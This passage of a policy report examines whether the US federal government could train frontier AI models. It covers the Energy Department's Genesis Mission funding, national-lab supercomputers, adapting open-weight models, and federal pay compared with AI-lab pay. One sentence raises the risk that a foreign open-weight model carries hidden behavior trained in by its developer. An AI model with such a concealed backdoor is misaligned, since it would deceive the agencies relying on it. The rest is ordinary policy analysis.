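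The administration also put nuclear weapons ahead of AI computing. It asked for an additional $7.1 billion in new money for nuclear weapons, while it offered the AI office only leftover hydrogen money and proposed a 1 percent cut to the scientific computing program. If the White House had seen federal AI supercomputers as a national emergency, it would presumably have requested more money, in a form Congress could approve more easily.

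Priority is therefore the main limit, but procedure affects which priorities can get funded. The AI office has to compete for money within the energy and water bill, which also pays for dams, river locks, nuclear warheads and the cleanup of contaminated sites. A program that spent $74 billion a year, or one percent of the federal budget, would cost more than the entire House version of that bill, which totals $62.5 billion. A subcommittee could not make room for it by trimming other programs. Party leaders and the president would have to agree to raise the total or pass a separate law, as they did in 2020.

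That agreement may become harder to reach in January. Democrats will lead the next Senate, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 23, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, so Republicans will then need Democratic support to pass a reconciliation law there. The current appropriations bills will also expire with the old Congress, and the new one will have to reintroduce them. If another stopgap lasts until March 31, the fiscal 2028 budget request will be due two months before Congress has to decide what the AI office gets for 2027.

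## The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories' computers

The $1.2 billion request would expand the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. It is the largest civilian AI program in the federal government, but the department has not announced a plan to train a general-purpose frontier model itself.

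### What the order created

In the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." An executive order can't appropriate money, and the tasks in this one depend on whatever Congress has provided. Whereas the Manhattan Project began by building factories, the Genesis Mission began by giving the energy secretary 90 days to identify the computers, storage and networks that the government and its partners already had.

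The central piece of the Genesis Mission is the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system meant to let researchers at one national laboratory use data, computers, AI models and instruments at the others. Department of Energy slides describe two groups that build much of it. The American Science Cloud links the laboratories' computers and data stores with commercial cloud services. The Transformational AI Models Consortium develops common tools for preparing data, testing models and coordinating AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps on their own.

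If the platform works as planned, a materials scientist could ask an agent to propose new compounds with a certain property. A supercomputer would simulate the most promising ones, a robotic laboratory would make and measure a few, and the agent would use the results to choose the next batch. People do these steps now, but often spend weeks moving data between incompatible systems or waiting for an instrument.

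The official aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In February 2026, the department published a list of 26 problems to start with, such as fusion energy, critical minerals and the control of particle accelerators. Other agencies joined in July. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes plans to train models on veterans' health records and genomes, on data about hundreds of rare childhood cancers, and on more than 150 petabytes of NASA observations. Other plans would speed up the design and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

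These plans make good use of data that frontier developers lack, such as the Energy Department's nuclear research records and the Department of Veterans Affairs' medical files. A federal model could well be the best in the world at predicting how a fusion plasma behaves, even if it were useless for writing software.

### Scientific models, and one more general one

The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models," which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks within a single field. Teams at the laboratories are developing them for fusion, the electricity grid, and images from X-ray and neutron facilities. Training works much as it does for a chatbot, but the data may be plasma measurements or microscope images instead of text, and the model is usually far smaller.

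The laboratories also build on companies' models. A Department of Energy fact sheet describes experts from all 17 laboratories producing "mission-ready models" based on industry's advances. Meta reports that some of the first projects, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, use AI models that Meta had already developed.

Genesis-Science-1, which the department announced in July with Arcee AI, a small San Francisco company, is the closest the mission comes to a general-purpose model. It should be able to write and repair scientific software, run simulations, analyze the results and recover when a tool fails. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company secures the compute, selects the training data, and trains and releases the model. The government contributes through scientists at the laboratories, who supply data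 and realistic tasks and judge whether the model's work is sound.

Arcee's previous large model indicates the likely scale. The company trained Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days, at a cost of about $20 million, according to The Decoder. A B300 does roughly the work of two and a half H100s, so the cluster equaled about 5,000 H100s, or 0.3 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the chips used 8-bit numbers and sustained 40 percent of their peak speed, both generous assumptions, the run took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a fortieth of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run on record.

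At Arcee's price per operation, matching the compute used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model, would cost about $860 million. That would take most of the $1.2 billion request and leave little for experiments, failed runs or the next model. Genesis-Science-1 may be larger than Trinity Large, but nothing in the department's plans suggests a run as big as Grok 4's.

In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) called the goal "Super Intelligence (SI) for science." It announced 18 research projects, most with several years of funding, but no program to build a superintelligent model.

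### What the announced billions consist of

Officials have announced several large sums for the Genesis Mission. Adding them together would give a misleading total, because some overlap and others aren't cash.

| Announced | Amount | What it is | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | more than $320 million | The department's first awards | Federal money from existing accounts |
| March 2026 | $293 million | A call for research proposals | Federal money from existing accounts |
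| July 2026 | more than $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | Awards, future calls, datasets and facilities |
| July 2026 | more than $800 million | Pledges from outside partners | Mostly in kind, with some direct funding |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Pledges from 11 companies | AI tools and compute credits |

The first awards, worth over $320 million, went to AI models, robotics and autonomous laboratories, according to GovConWire. In December 2025, the department was operating under a stopgap funding law that barred new programs, so it must have used money that Congress had already provided. Some of that money was new funding for AI, since the July 2025 reconciliation law had included $150 million for scientific data and models and used the name "American science cloud." But the awards also covered established work, including a program that has paired scientists with computing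 specialists since 2001.

In March 2026 the department invited proposals for another $293 million. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to test an idea, and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years. In July it selected 278 projects. According to Skinner (2026), universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. If the awards use the whole $293 million, they average about $1 million a project.

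Skinner also writes that the 278 projects share "up to $5 billion," but this can't be right. Even if every project had received the maximum of $15 million, the total would be only $4.2 billion, and many of the awards were small. The White House used the $5 billion figure for commitments across the government.

The October awards added $159 million and brought the total to 297 projects. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that the department received more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in its history. Only about 6 percent won funding, so the program doesn't lack interested scientists. But hundreds of separate teams can't pool their grants for one large training run, and the department chose them for other work.

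The department's own awards in the first year therefore total between $613 million and $772 million, depending on whether the October awards came out of the $293 million. Either total is less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute expense for one quarter. Most of the money would have funded scientific research anyway, though not necessarily by the same people.

#### The $5 billion across the government

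The "more than $5 billion" figure is much harder to interpret. *3-Minute Read* (2026), from UIDP, an association of companies and universities, puts "commitments" in quotation marks and notes that agencies are contributing future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities as well as awards. A dataset can be very valuable to researchers, but opening an existing one doesn't add its value to the federal budget.

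Skinner lists some of the spending. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is spending $400 million over four years on 20 laboratories that researchers can operate remotely with AI, $83 million on centers for data, and up to $100 million on datasets for training models. The Defense Department planned to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. If all the defense money counts toward the $5 billion, at least a quarter of that total depends on appropriations that Congress had not passed by early December.

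None of these items is a frontier training program either. Funding for one of the larger defense projects, a biosecurity computing system that the department is developing with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, would grow from $30 million in 2026 to $150 million in 2027. This is a serious investment in one field, but Arcee's run alone cost two thirds of the project's first-year budget.

#### The companies' $2.4 billion

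Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Eight other companies, including Anthropic and Google, also made pledges. The pledges consist of AI tools and compute credits, which researchers can use instead of money to pay for a company's services. These pledges may include some of the $800 million that partners had promised by July.

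Microsoft's $60 million pledge consists of $40 million of cloud and AI credits, spread over three years, and $20 million of help from engineers (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). IBM promised up to $50 million of access to quantum computers over five years. These commitments are valuable to researchers, who would otherwise have had to pay for the services. The pledges probably cost the companies less than the stated amounts, since honoring a credit costs less than its list price, especially if the machines would otherwise be idle.

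Credits also give the government less freedom than an appropriation, because it can't use them to hire an engineer or buy chips from a competitor. Leading developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model. The companies get scientists who know their products and can show what those products can do. They risk very little, since OpenAI's $200 million is 0.4 percent of the $50 billion it expected to spend on compute in 2026.

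### Five new machines

A new kind of partnership has also helped the department get computers faster than usual. Three of its new machines, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, depend on company investment. Doudna and Discovery are successors to supercomputers the department already operates.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI355X | Live since November 2026 |
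| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned for 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned to follow Equinox |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley, California | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned for late 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI430X | Delivery planned for 2028, users in 2029 |

Amir (2026) reported on November 20, in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, that Lux is the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, so neither of the Argonne machines had opened by then. Days earlier, Lux had entered the TOP500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, describes Lux as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department, the other being Discovery.

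The TOP500 ranks computers by how fast they solve a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers, which suits physics simulations. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Many private AI clusters don't appear in the ranking because their owners have no reason to interrupt paid work to run the test. A high rank therefore doesn't mean a machine is among the largest for AI.

#### Who pays, and who gets the time

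When the department announced the AMD deal in October 2025, an official said that the companies would supply the capital and the machines, the department would host the machines, and the two sides would share the computing power. The Argonne machines, which Nvidia and Oracle are providing, follow a similar model. The announcements didn't include the number of computing hours each side would get.

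The arrangement gives the companies space at sites that already have power, cooling and specialist staff, all of which are scarce, and lets the laboratories get modern chips without waiting for Congress to appropriate their full price. Lux opened about 13 months after its announcement, some months later than AMD had planned but still fast for a federal supercomputer. Discovery, announced on the same day, won't have users until 2029 even if it arrives on time.

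But hosting the partnership machines still costs the government money, and part of the $1.2 billion request was for running them and upgrading their sites. The government also has less control over a computer it shares with a company than over one it buys, because it has to respect the company's share. To use all of Solstice for a training run, officials would have to negotiate with Nvidia and Oracle or take over the companies' time by some legal means.

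On the department's traditional machines, scientists compete for time by submitting research proposals. At Oak Ridge and Argonne, one annual competition distributes about 60 percent of the hours, and the rest goes mainly to the department's own priorities and to urgent or preliminary work. Researchers who publish their results generally pay nothing. The department's nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has its own machines, including El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. In July 2026 it presented plans for two more at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

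### A 100-day run on every machine

A Department of Energy presentation puts the computing power of the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPs, or 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, at only about 230 megawatts. The computing figure is for "low precision" calculations, which use numbers with few bits.

Suppose the department stopped all other work and trained one model on everything for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, as in the earlier estimates for a national project, the run would take

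4 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This would be about 28 times the size of Grok 4's training run. If it were realistic, the government could train a bigger model than any on record without buying more chips.

The peak figure overstates the speed available for training, though. Nvidia rated Equinox and Solstice at 2.2 zettaFLOPs together, more than half of the department's total. That comes to 20 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, a speed that a Blackwell chip reaches only with 4-bit numbers and a technique that skips half of the calculations. Developers normally train with more precise numbers and don't skip calculations. With 8-bit numbers and no skipped calculations, the same chip peaks at around 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a quarter as much.

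If the department counted its other machines in a similar way, the whole collection would have a useful peak of about 1 zettaFLOP, and the 100-day run would reach about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, still seven times Grok 4's total. In 8-bit computing, the collection would match about 500,000 H100s, compared with the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The power figure suggests that even 500,000 may be too high. OpenAI's data centers had about 1.1 kilowatts of capacity for each H100-equivalent, and at that rate 230 megawatts would support only about 210,000. Newer chips are more efficient, so the true figure is probably between the two. All of the department's computers, including those not yet built, would together use less power than the roughly 320 megawatts that xAI's chips were drawing at a single site, Colossus 1, in mid-2025.

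#### Why the department could not do it

Most of this computing power isn't running yet. Solstice accounts for about half of the 4 zettaFLOPs and hadn't opened by late November. The older machines contribute very little to the total. Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne were among the fastest in the world when they opened, but their designers chose the chips mainly for precise simulations.

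The machines are also hundreds or thousands of miles apart. In ordinary training, each chip processes a small part of the data, then all the chips combine their results and update the parameters before continuing. This happens many thousands of times, and a delay anywhere holds up the rest. Companies have trained models across several data centers, using dedicated connections and methods that combine results less often. The laboratories have a fast research network, but they would also have to coordinate chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, which differ in speed and need different software. The run might finish sooner without the slowest machines.

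The machines are also already in use. The weapons laboratories simulate nuclear explosions because the United States stopped testing real ones in 1992, and they do this on classified systems that can't simply be connected to the others. Thousands of other scientists use the open machines for research on materials, climate, fusion and medicine. Taking all the machines for 100 days would stop much of this work, including many of the projects the Genesis Mission is paying for.

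The department can change its priorities quickly if it has to. In March 2020, within weeks of Covid becoming a national emergency, it joined other agencies, universities and companies in offering supercomputer time for research on the disease. It could presumably also clear a large part of one machine for an urgent AI project.

Solstice would be the obvious choice for such a project. Using 8-bit numbers at the same 40 percent efficiency, its 100,000 chips could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times Grok 4's total. Plans for Lux called for roughly 10,000 chips, which could do a tenth as much, or about a third of Grok 4's total.

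The government may soon host a computer that could train a frontier model by the standards of 2025. But newer models have probably used more compute than Grok 4, and private developers have bought much larger clusters. Musk planned to start Colossus 2 with 550,000 chips of about the same generation as Solstice's. The department would also have to set aside a second large machine, or use Solstice for much longer, to run the experiments that come before the main training run.

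### The government's shrinking share

Public institutions once owned most of the leading AI computers. A 2025 Epoch AI survey found that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset had risen from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities had fallen below 20 percent. The performance of the leading private machines had grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public ones. At the time, the largest public machine for AI, El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus.

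The survey probably overstated the public share. It covered only a small part of the world's AI computers, and governments usually announce theirs, while companies often don't.

By Epoch AI's later estimates, the five leading frontier developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Based on published chip counts, the Energy Department's running supercomputers, including Lux, have roughly 100,000, or less than 2 percent of that. Solstice and Equinox would add around 250,000 if both opened as planned, more than tripling the department's capacity for AI, but private developers will have added far more by then.

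The department has kept building some of the world's best supercomputers for simulation, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. But private demand for AI grew so quickly that machines on this scale are now small by the industry's standards. A tenfold increase in the department's AI computing would be a remarkable achievement in federal procurement, but it would still leave the department with less than OpenAI had at the end of last year.

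#### Computers for universities

NSF pays for most of the federal computing that academic AI researchers use outside the national laboratories. NSF's newest machine, Horizon, opened to early users at the University of Texas at Austin on November 17, 2026. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, calls it the most powerful academic supercomputer in the country. It was planned to have about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s.

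NSF also leads the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with contributions from other agencies and companies. A year earlier, a federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, and the pilot has run on far less. In September 2026, NSF announced a new center to expand access to computing and other resources (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

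The purpose is to let many academics study AI, including its weaknesses, without working for a company. This could help the government steer private developers, since it needs independent experts who understand large models. But the resource can't train a frontier model, for the same reason the laboratories can't. Hundreds of research teams share a machine that would be too small even if one team had all of it.

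### Adapting open-weight models

The government could avoid the most expensive part of development by starting with an open-weight model. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a model and train it further without repeating the basic training, which takes most of the data and much of the compute.

A laboratory would typically adapt such a model in two stages. It would first continue the basic training on specialized text, code and data to teach the model the field. It would then give the model realistic tasks, such as finding the error in a failed simulation, and reinforce the attempts that worked. The second stage depends heavily on good tasks and reliable ways to score them, which the laboratories' scientists are unusually well placed to provide.

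In August the Department of Energy launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which it describes as an effort to produce open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). The department asked outside organizations to contribute existing base models, pretraining data, or work on adapting models to particular fields. Genesis-Science-1 is to be the first model in the series. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* reports that further deadlines for contributors should come about every three months.

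Laboratories have reasons besides cost to use models with open weights. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that they may need to run a model inside their own systems, keep the same version for years and avoid depending permanently on a company's online service. A weapons laboratory, for example, can't send classified data to a public website. A scientist who wants to repeat an experiment in 2030 will need the same model, which a company might have withdrawn by then. With open weights, a laboratory doesn't need a company's permission for each use, and the company can't cut off a model the laboratory already has.

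However, Chinese developers produce many of the best open-weight models that American agencies could use as a base, and The Decoder describes these developers as dominating the field. An agency can run a Chinese model on its own computers without sending data to China, but nobody can reliably inspect the model's billions of parameters for hidden behavior that its developer trained into it. Few officials would want to take that risk with weapons research.

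The American options are improving. In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, along with support for further training, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Arcee has shown that a company with only 30 employees, by VentureBeat's count, can also train a respectable model. Its run cost $20 million, which is a third more than the largest award in the department's March call but only about 7 percent of the call's $293 million. Paying American companies to train open models therefore looks like a sensible use of federal money.

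A program that started from open-weight models would still be behind. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, and the government would need more time to adapt a model, test it and approve it for sensitive work. If the base model was six months behind and these steps took another six, officials would receive a model with the general abilities of one that companies had sold a year earlier. Switching to newer open-weight models as they came out would not eliminate the lag.

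For much of the Genesis Mission's work, that may not matter. A model with access to unpublished experiments and decades of simulation results might beat a more capable general model at a particular scientific task. But a year is a long time for work that depends on general ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software or conducting AI research. The government would probably want the companies' best closed models for those tasks, and the credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will get scientists used to those companies' models.

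The route also depends on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. Meta or a Chinese developer could stop if it decided its best models were too valuable or too dangerous to share. The government could keep the last published version but would then have to train the next one itself or pay a company such as Arcee to do so, and the cost would rise quickly if it wanted to stay close to the frontier.

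Adapting models would at least reduce the number of specialists the government needed. A few dozen good engineers could do useful work with an existing model and a machine the size of Lux. But they would have to know how to train large models, and frontier developers want to hire the same people.

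## Federal AI hiring against laboratory pay

An agency hiring engineers to train large models could pay them at most $197,200 a year on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. Anthropic's employees cost the company about $1.3 million each per year, including stock, benefits and payroll taxes. Agencies can legally pay more than the General Schedule allows, but the most generous options cover few people, and agencies have made little use of them.

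### The pay ceiling and the ways around it

| Route | Highest pay | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General Schedule | $197,200 | Legal ceiling on the whole scale |
| Special rates for scarce occupations | $197,200 | Same ceiling |
| Senior scientific posts | $228,000 | Agencies have few of them |
| Critical-position pay | $253,100, or more with special approval | 800 posts across the government |
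| Loans from universities | The lender's normal salary | Four years at most, and no company staff |
| Contractor-run laboratories | About $670,000 reimbursed per person in 2025 | Energy Department review of pay |

Special rates mainly help junior staff, because an agency can raise their pay a long way before reaching the ceiling. Some departments have replaced the 15 grades with a few broad pay bands, but this doesn't raise the ceiling. The highest band in the Department of Commerce's *Special Pay Tables* (2026) also stops at $197,200. Direct-hire authority, which covers several AI-related occupations, saves time by letting an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants, but it doesn't raise pay.

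Critical-position pay is the most flexible route to higher pay for civil servants. Congress created it in 1990 for jobs that need extremely high expertise and are critical to an agency's mission. *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026), an Office of Personnel Management (OPM) rule that took effect on August 26, sets the default maximum at the official rate for cabinet secretaries, $253,100. OPM's director can approve more if market data justify it, with no upper limit. Previously, the regulations required "exceptional circumstances" for the cabinet rate and the president's written approval for anything higher.

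Agencies could use critical-position pay for 65 posts in 2025, but they paid it to 25 people. The law allows 800 such posts across the government. In May 2026, President Trump set aside up to 400 of them, with pay of up to $400,000 each, for people working on national-security investments. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), in *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals*, says these people will be investment, engineering, financial and legal specialists who help expand supplies of critical minerals and similar goods. If agencies fill all 400 posts and keep the existing 65, 335 will remain for everything else, including AI.

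OPM (2026) has encouraged agencies to make full use of the authority and has named information technology, data and research among the suitable fields, according to NAGE, a union that represents federal employees. But the higher rate comes up for review every year, and an agency can reduce or end it. The employee has no right to appeal. Someone who gave up company stock for a federal job might reasonably want more security.

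Universities, nonprofits and state governments can lend staff to federal agencies for two years, extendable to four. The lender keeps paying the person's normal salary and the agency reimburses it, so the General Schedule ceiling doesn't apply. The National Science Foundation has long relied on such loans, and its inspector general found in a 2013 audit that the highest-paid borrowed scientist earned just over $300,000. This works well for a professor who studies large models, but the law doesn't let companies lend staff this way, and most people who have managed a very large training run work for companies.

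The contractors that run the national laboratories can pay more than agencies. Federal law limits how much of each contractor employee's compensation the government will reimburse, to about $670,000 in 2025, but agency heads may make exceptions for scientists and engineers. In principle, this makes the laboratories the best route for a program that needs a few hundred highly paid researchers. However, a laboratory that paid its AI staff five times as much as its best physicists would have trouble justifying the difference to the physicists, and probably to Congress.

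### What frontier developers pay

The best evidence on pay comes from Anthropic's share sale. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and spent $1.7 billion on them in the third quarter. In *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates that this is $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year.

About $1.1 billion of the total was stock compensation, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), which relays a Business Insider report. That is roughly $830,000 per employee at an annual rate. Salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes make up the other $450,000 or so. Even without stock, Anthropic's average is more than twice the General Schedule salary ceiling, though a federal employee also costs more than their salary. The average includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople as well as researchers, and senior researchers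 presumably get considerably more.

A much larger figure appeared in the news when Anthropic set its share price at $83. The company's final prospectus listed about 1.77 billion shares under employee stock options and 1.03 billion in restricted stock units, which turn into shares after a period of service. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides their total value by 5,300 workers to get about $43.9 million each. This doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options. It is also wealth accumulated over several years in which the share price soared, so it is a poor guide to annual pay.

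The wealth is also spread very unevenly. At least 400 early employees hold $100 million or more each, according to CNBC, as cited in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). Someone who joined in 2026 would have far less, and would have received stock at a price that left less room for further gains.

Evidence on OpenAI is thinner. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of roughly 4,000. If both figures are right, seven-figure pay is normal at the two leading independent developers and not limited to their top employees.

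In its 2025 recruiting campaign, Meta offered much larger sums to far fewer people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported a $250 million package over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. According to Kabir, one researcher left Meta in September 2026, only a year after being recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

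Those packages usually depended on the recipient staying for years, and sometimes on the company's performance. They went to people whom several companies wanted at once. A government program wouldn't have to pay everyone this way, but it might need a few such people to lead the work, and a large offer from Meta evidently didn't always keep them.

### The cost of 500 senior researchers

If the government hired 500 senior AI researchers and engineers, it would have a strong team, large enough to plan training runs, conduct experiments and manage a cluster. The table compares their pay with Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on research compute, roughly $27 billion.

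| Annual pay per person | Total for 500 | Share of Anthropic's research compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $197,200 (General Schedule ceiling) | $99 million | 0.4% |
| $1.3 million (Anthropic's average cost) | $640 million | 2.4% |
| $3 million | $1.5 billion | 5.6% |
| $10 million | $5 billion | 19% |

Pay of $3 million is plausible for senior staff at companies where the average is above $1 million, though real offers would vary widely. At that rate, the government would pay about $1.4 billion more than the General Schedule allows, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks.

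The researchers would also lose their unvested stock. Replacing $20 million of it for each of them would cost the government another $10 billion, paid once. That is a very large sum to spend on staff, but it is about one quarter of Anthropic's compute expense, so a program that could afford the computers could also afford to replace the stock.

For a program of this size, the pay rules are a bigger obstacle than the money. Critical-position pay has no fixed upper limit, but only 335 posts remain, too few for 500 people, and OPM would have to approve salaries more than seven times the president's $400,000. Congress could solve this with a short exemption, as it has for other professions. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, can pay some doctors as much as the president earns.

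The $1.5 billion payroll exceeds the entire $1.2 billion request for the Office of AI and Quantum. A program big enough to rival Anthropic could easily pay market rates, but a small one with an ordinary agency budget can't, even if the law allows it.

The calculation also assumes that 500 suitable people would accept. Developers would make counteroffers, and the best researchers may care more about working with the strongest team on the largest cluster than about another million dollars. The government would have to build such a cluster before it could offer researchers access to one.

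### The Tech Force

The US Tech Force, the largest current federal effort to recruit technologists, plans to hire about 1,000 people a year for terms of one or two years. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced the program on December 15, 2025. Most recruits would be early in their careers, and companies would lend experienced managers. About thirty companies agreed to help, including OpenAI, Google's public-sector business, Microsoft and Nvidia. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes a branch of the program that recruits software engineers for the Pentagon.

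The early-career jobs pay $150,000 to $200,000, which is generous by federal standards. The US Digital Corps, an older, similar program, starts its Washington fellows at $86,000, according to Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). At an average of $175,000, a thousand fellows would cost $175 million a year in salaries, about a tenth of what Anthropic spends on staff in one quarter.

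Fortune (2025) reported that Kupor wanted the first group at work by the end of March 2026. Agencies received their first lists of software and data engineers that month, according to Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026). By May 27, agencies had hired about 200 people (FedScoop, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*, 2026), but Nextgov found that only 10 had started. The first technologist to come directly from a partner company started around the beginning of June.

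The housing department's chief information officer told Nextgov that the delays weren't OPM's fault, because the agencies' own personnel offices had other priorities. The program's design also contributes to the delays, since OPM finds and tests the candidates but each agency has to hire them and pay them from its existing budget. *US Tech Force*, by the legal research group LawAI, describes the same weakness in an earlier program, the Presidential Management Fellows. OPM selected the finalists, but over ten years about half of them never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and some candidates gave up waiting.

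The Tech Force has still hired faster than the Biden administration's AI hiring campaign, which brought in about 250 people in its first year. The Tech Force hired nearly as many in under six months, though few had started work. But its main purpose is to modernize federal software, and an early-career engineer who can repair a benefits system usually can't plan a frontier training run.

### The American and British testing institutes

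The government also needs experts to test companies' models. This is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Congress gave the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, $10 million for fiscal 2024. At $250,000 per person for salary, benefits and overhead, that would support 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

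The institute did attract some prominent specialists, including Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who became its head of AI safety in 2024. But its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and the Commerce Department changed the institute's name and mission that June. Many of its employees were recent hires when the administration was dismissing thousands of people on probation across the government. New federal employees usually spend a year or more on probation, when agencies can dismiss them easily, so the staff of any new federal AI program would be similarly vulnerable at first.

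Britain started its equivalent, now called the AI Security Institute, with £100 million in 2023. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Its recruits include Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI.

The British institute paid far less than the companies. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range was about $190,000, slightly less than the General Schedule ceiling, and the government had to add a special allowance to ordinary civil service salaries to reach it. London salaries are generally lower than San Francisco's, so this pay is more competitive for local candidates. Still, the institute has shown that a government can hire some very good people for a fraction of what companies offer if it gives them interesting work, a stable budget and access to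 new models.

### Would mission-driven staff cost less?

*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues that the government should build and run AI systems itself. It also claims that investment in public technologists would pay for itself. A "more affordable mission-driven staff" would build systems for public purposes and judge companies' products more accurately, so agencies would waste less money on bad contracts.

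Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked in government and industry, calls the claim "patently absurd." In Lockwood's view, the paper confuses AI with ordinary government software such as healthcare.gov, and anyone the government trains in AI will soon notice that companies pay more. Experts will keep leaving unless the government offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. Lockwood also thinks it makes no sense to develop a parallel federal capability to train frontier models, because it would cost too much even for a government.

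The British institute is evidence against the strongest form of Lockwood's argument, since some excellent people accept much less money for public work, at least for a few years. The Vanderbilt paper is probably also right that a small expert staff can save more than it costs. An agency about to sign a $200 million AI contract would do well to spend $2 million on people who can tell whether the product works.

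But testing models takes dozens of specialists, while training them at the frontier takes hundreds who stay together through several generations of models. Finding hundreds of people who will accept a pay cut of 80 or 90 percent is much harder. Private employers can offer a mission too. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money, so a researcher who wants to make AI safe can do that there and also get rich.

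Anthropic's share sale could help the government recruit. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and will be able to sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 results. By spring, hundreds of people with frontier experience will have enough money to take a job at any salary. Some may want to spend a few years in public service, as bankers and lawyers have often done after becoming wealthy.

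Lab employees who join the government would still have to deal with their remaining stock. Federal employees may not take part in decisions that affect their own finances, which would rule out most AI policy work for someone with $20 million in Anthropic shares. They can sell, and if ethics officials require the sale, a certificate of divestiture lets them postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. The deferral is a financial advantage of federal work for employees who want to diversify anyway.

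Unvested stock is harder to handle, and the senior managers the program most needs from industry have the most of it at stake. Tech Force participants from partner companies must take unpaid leave or resign. Kupor says they can keep their deferred compensation while on leave, but LawAI notes that companies and agency ethics offices may have to examine each case, and that their conclusions could change if a person's assignment changes.

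### Clearances, citizenship and hiring time

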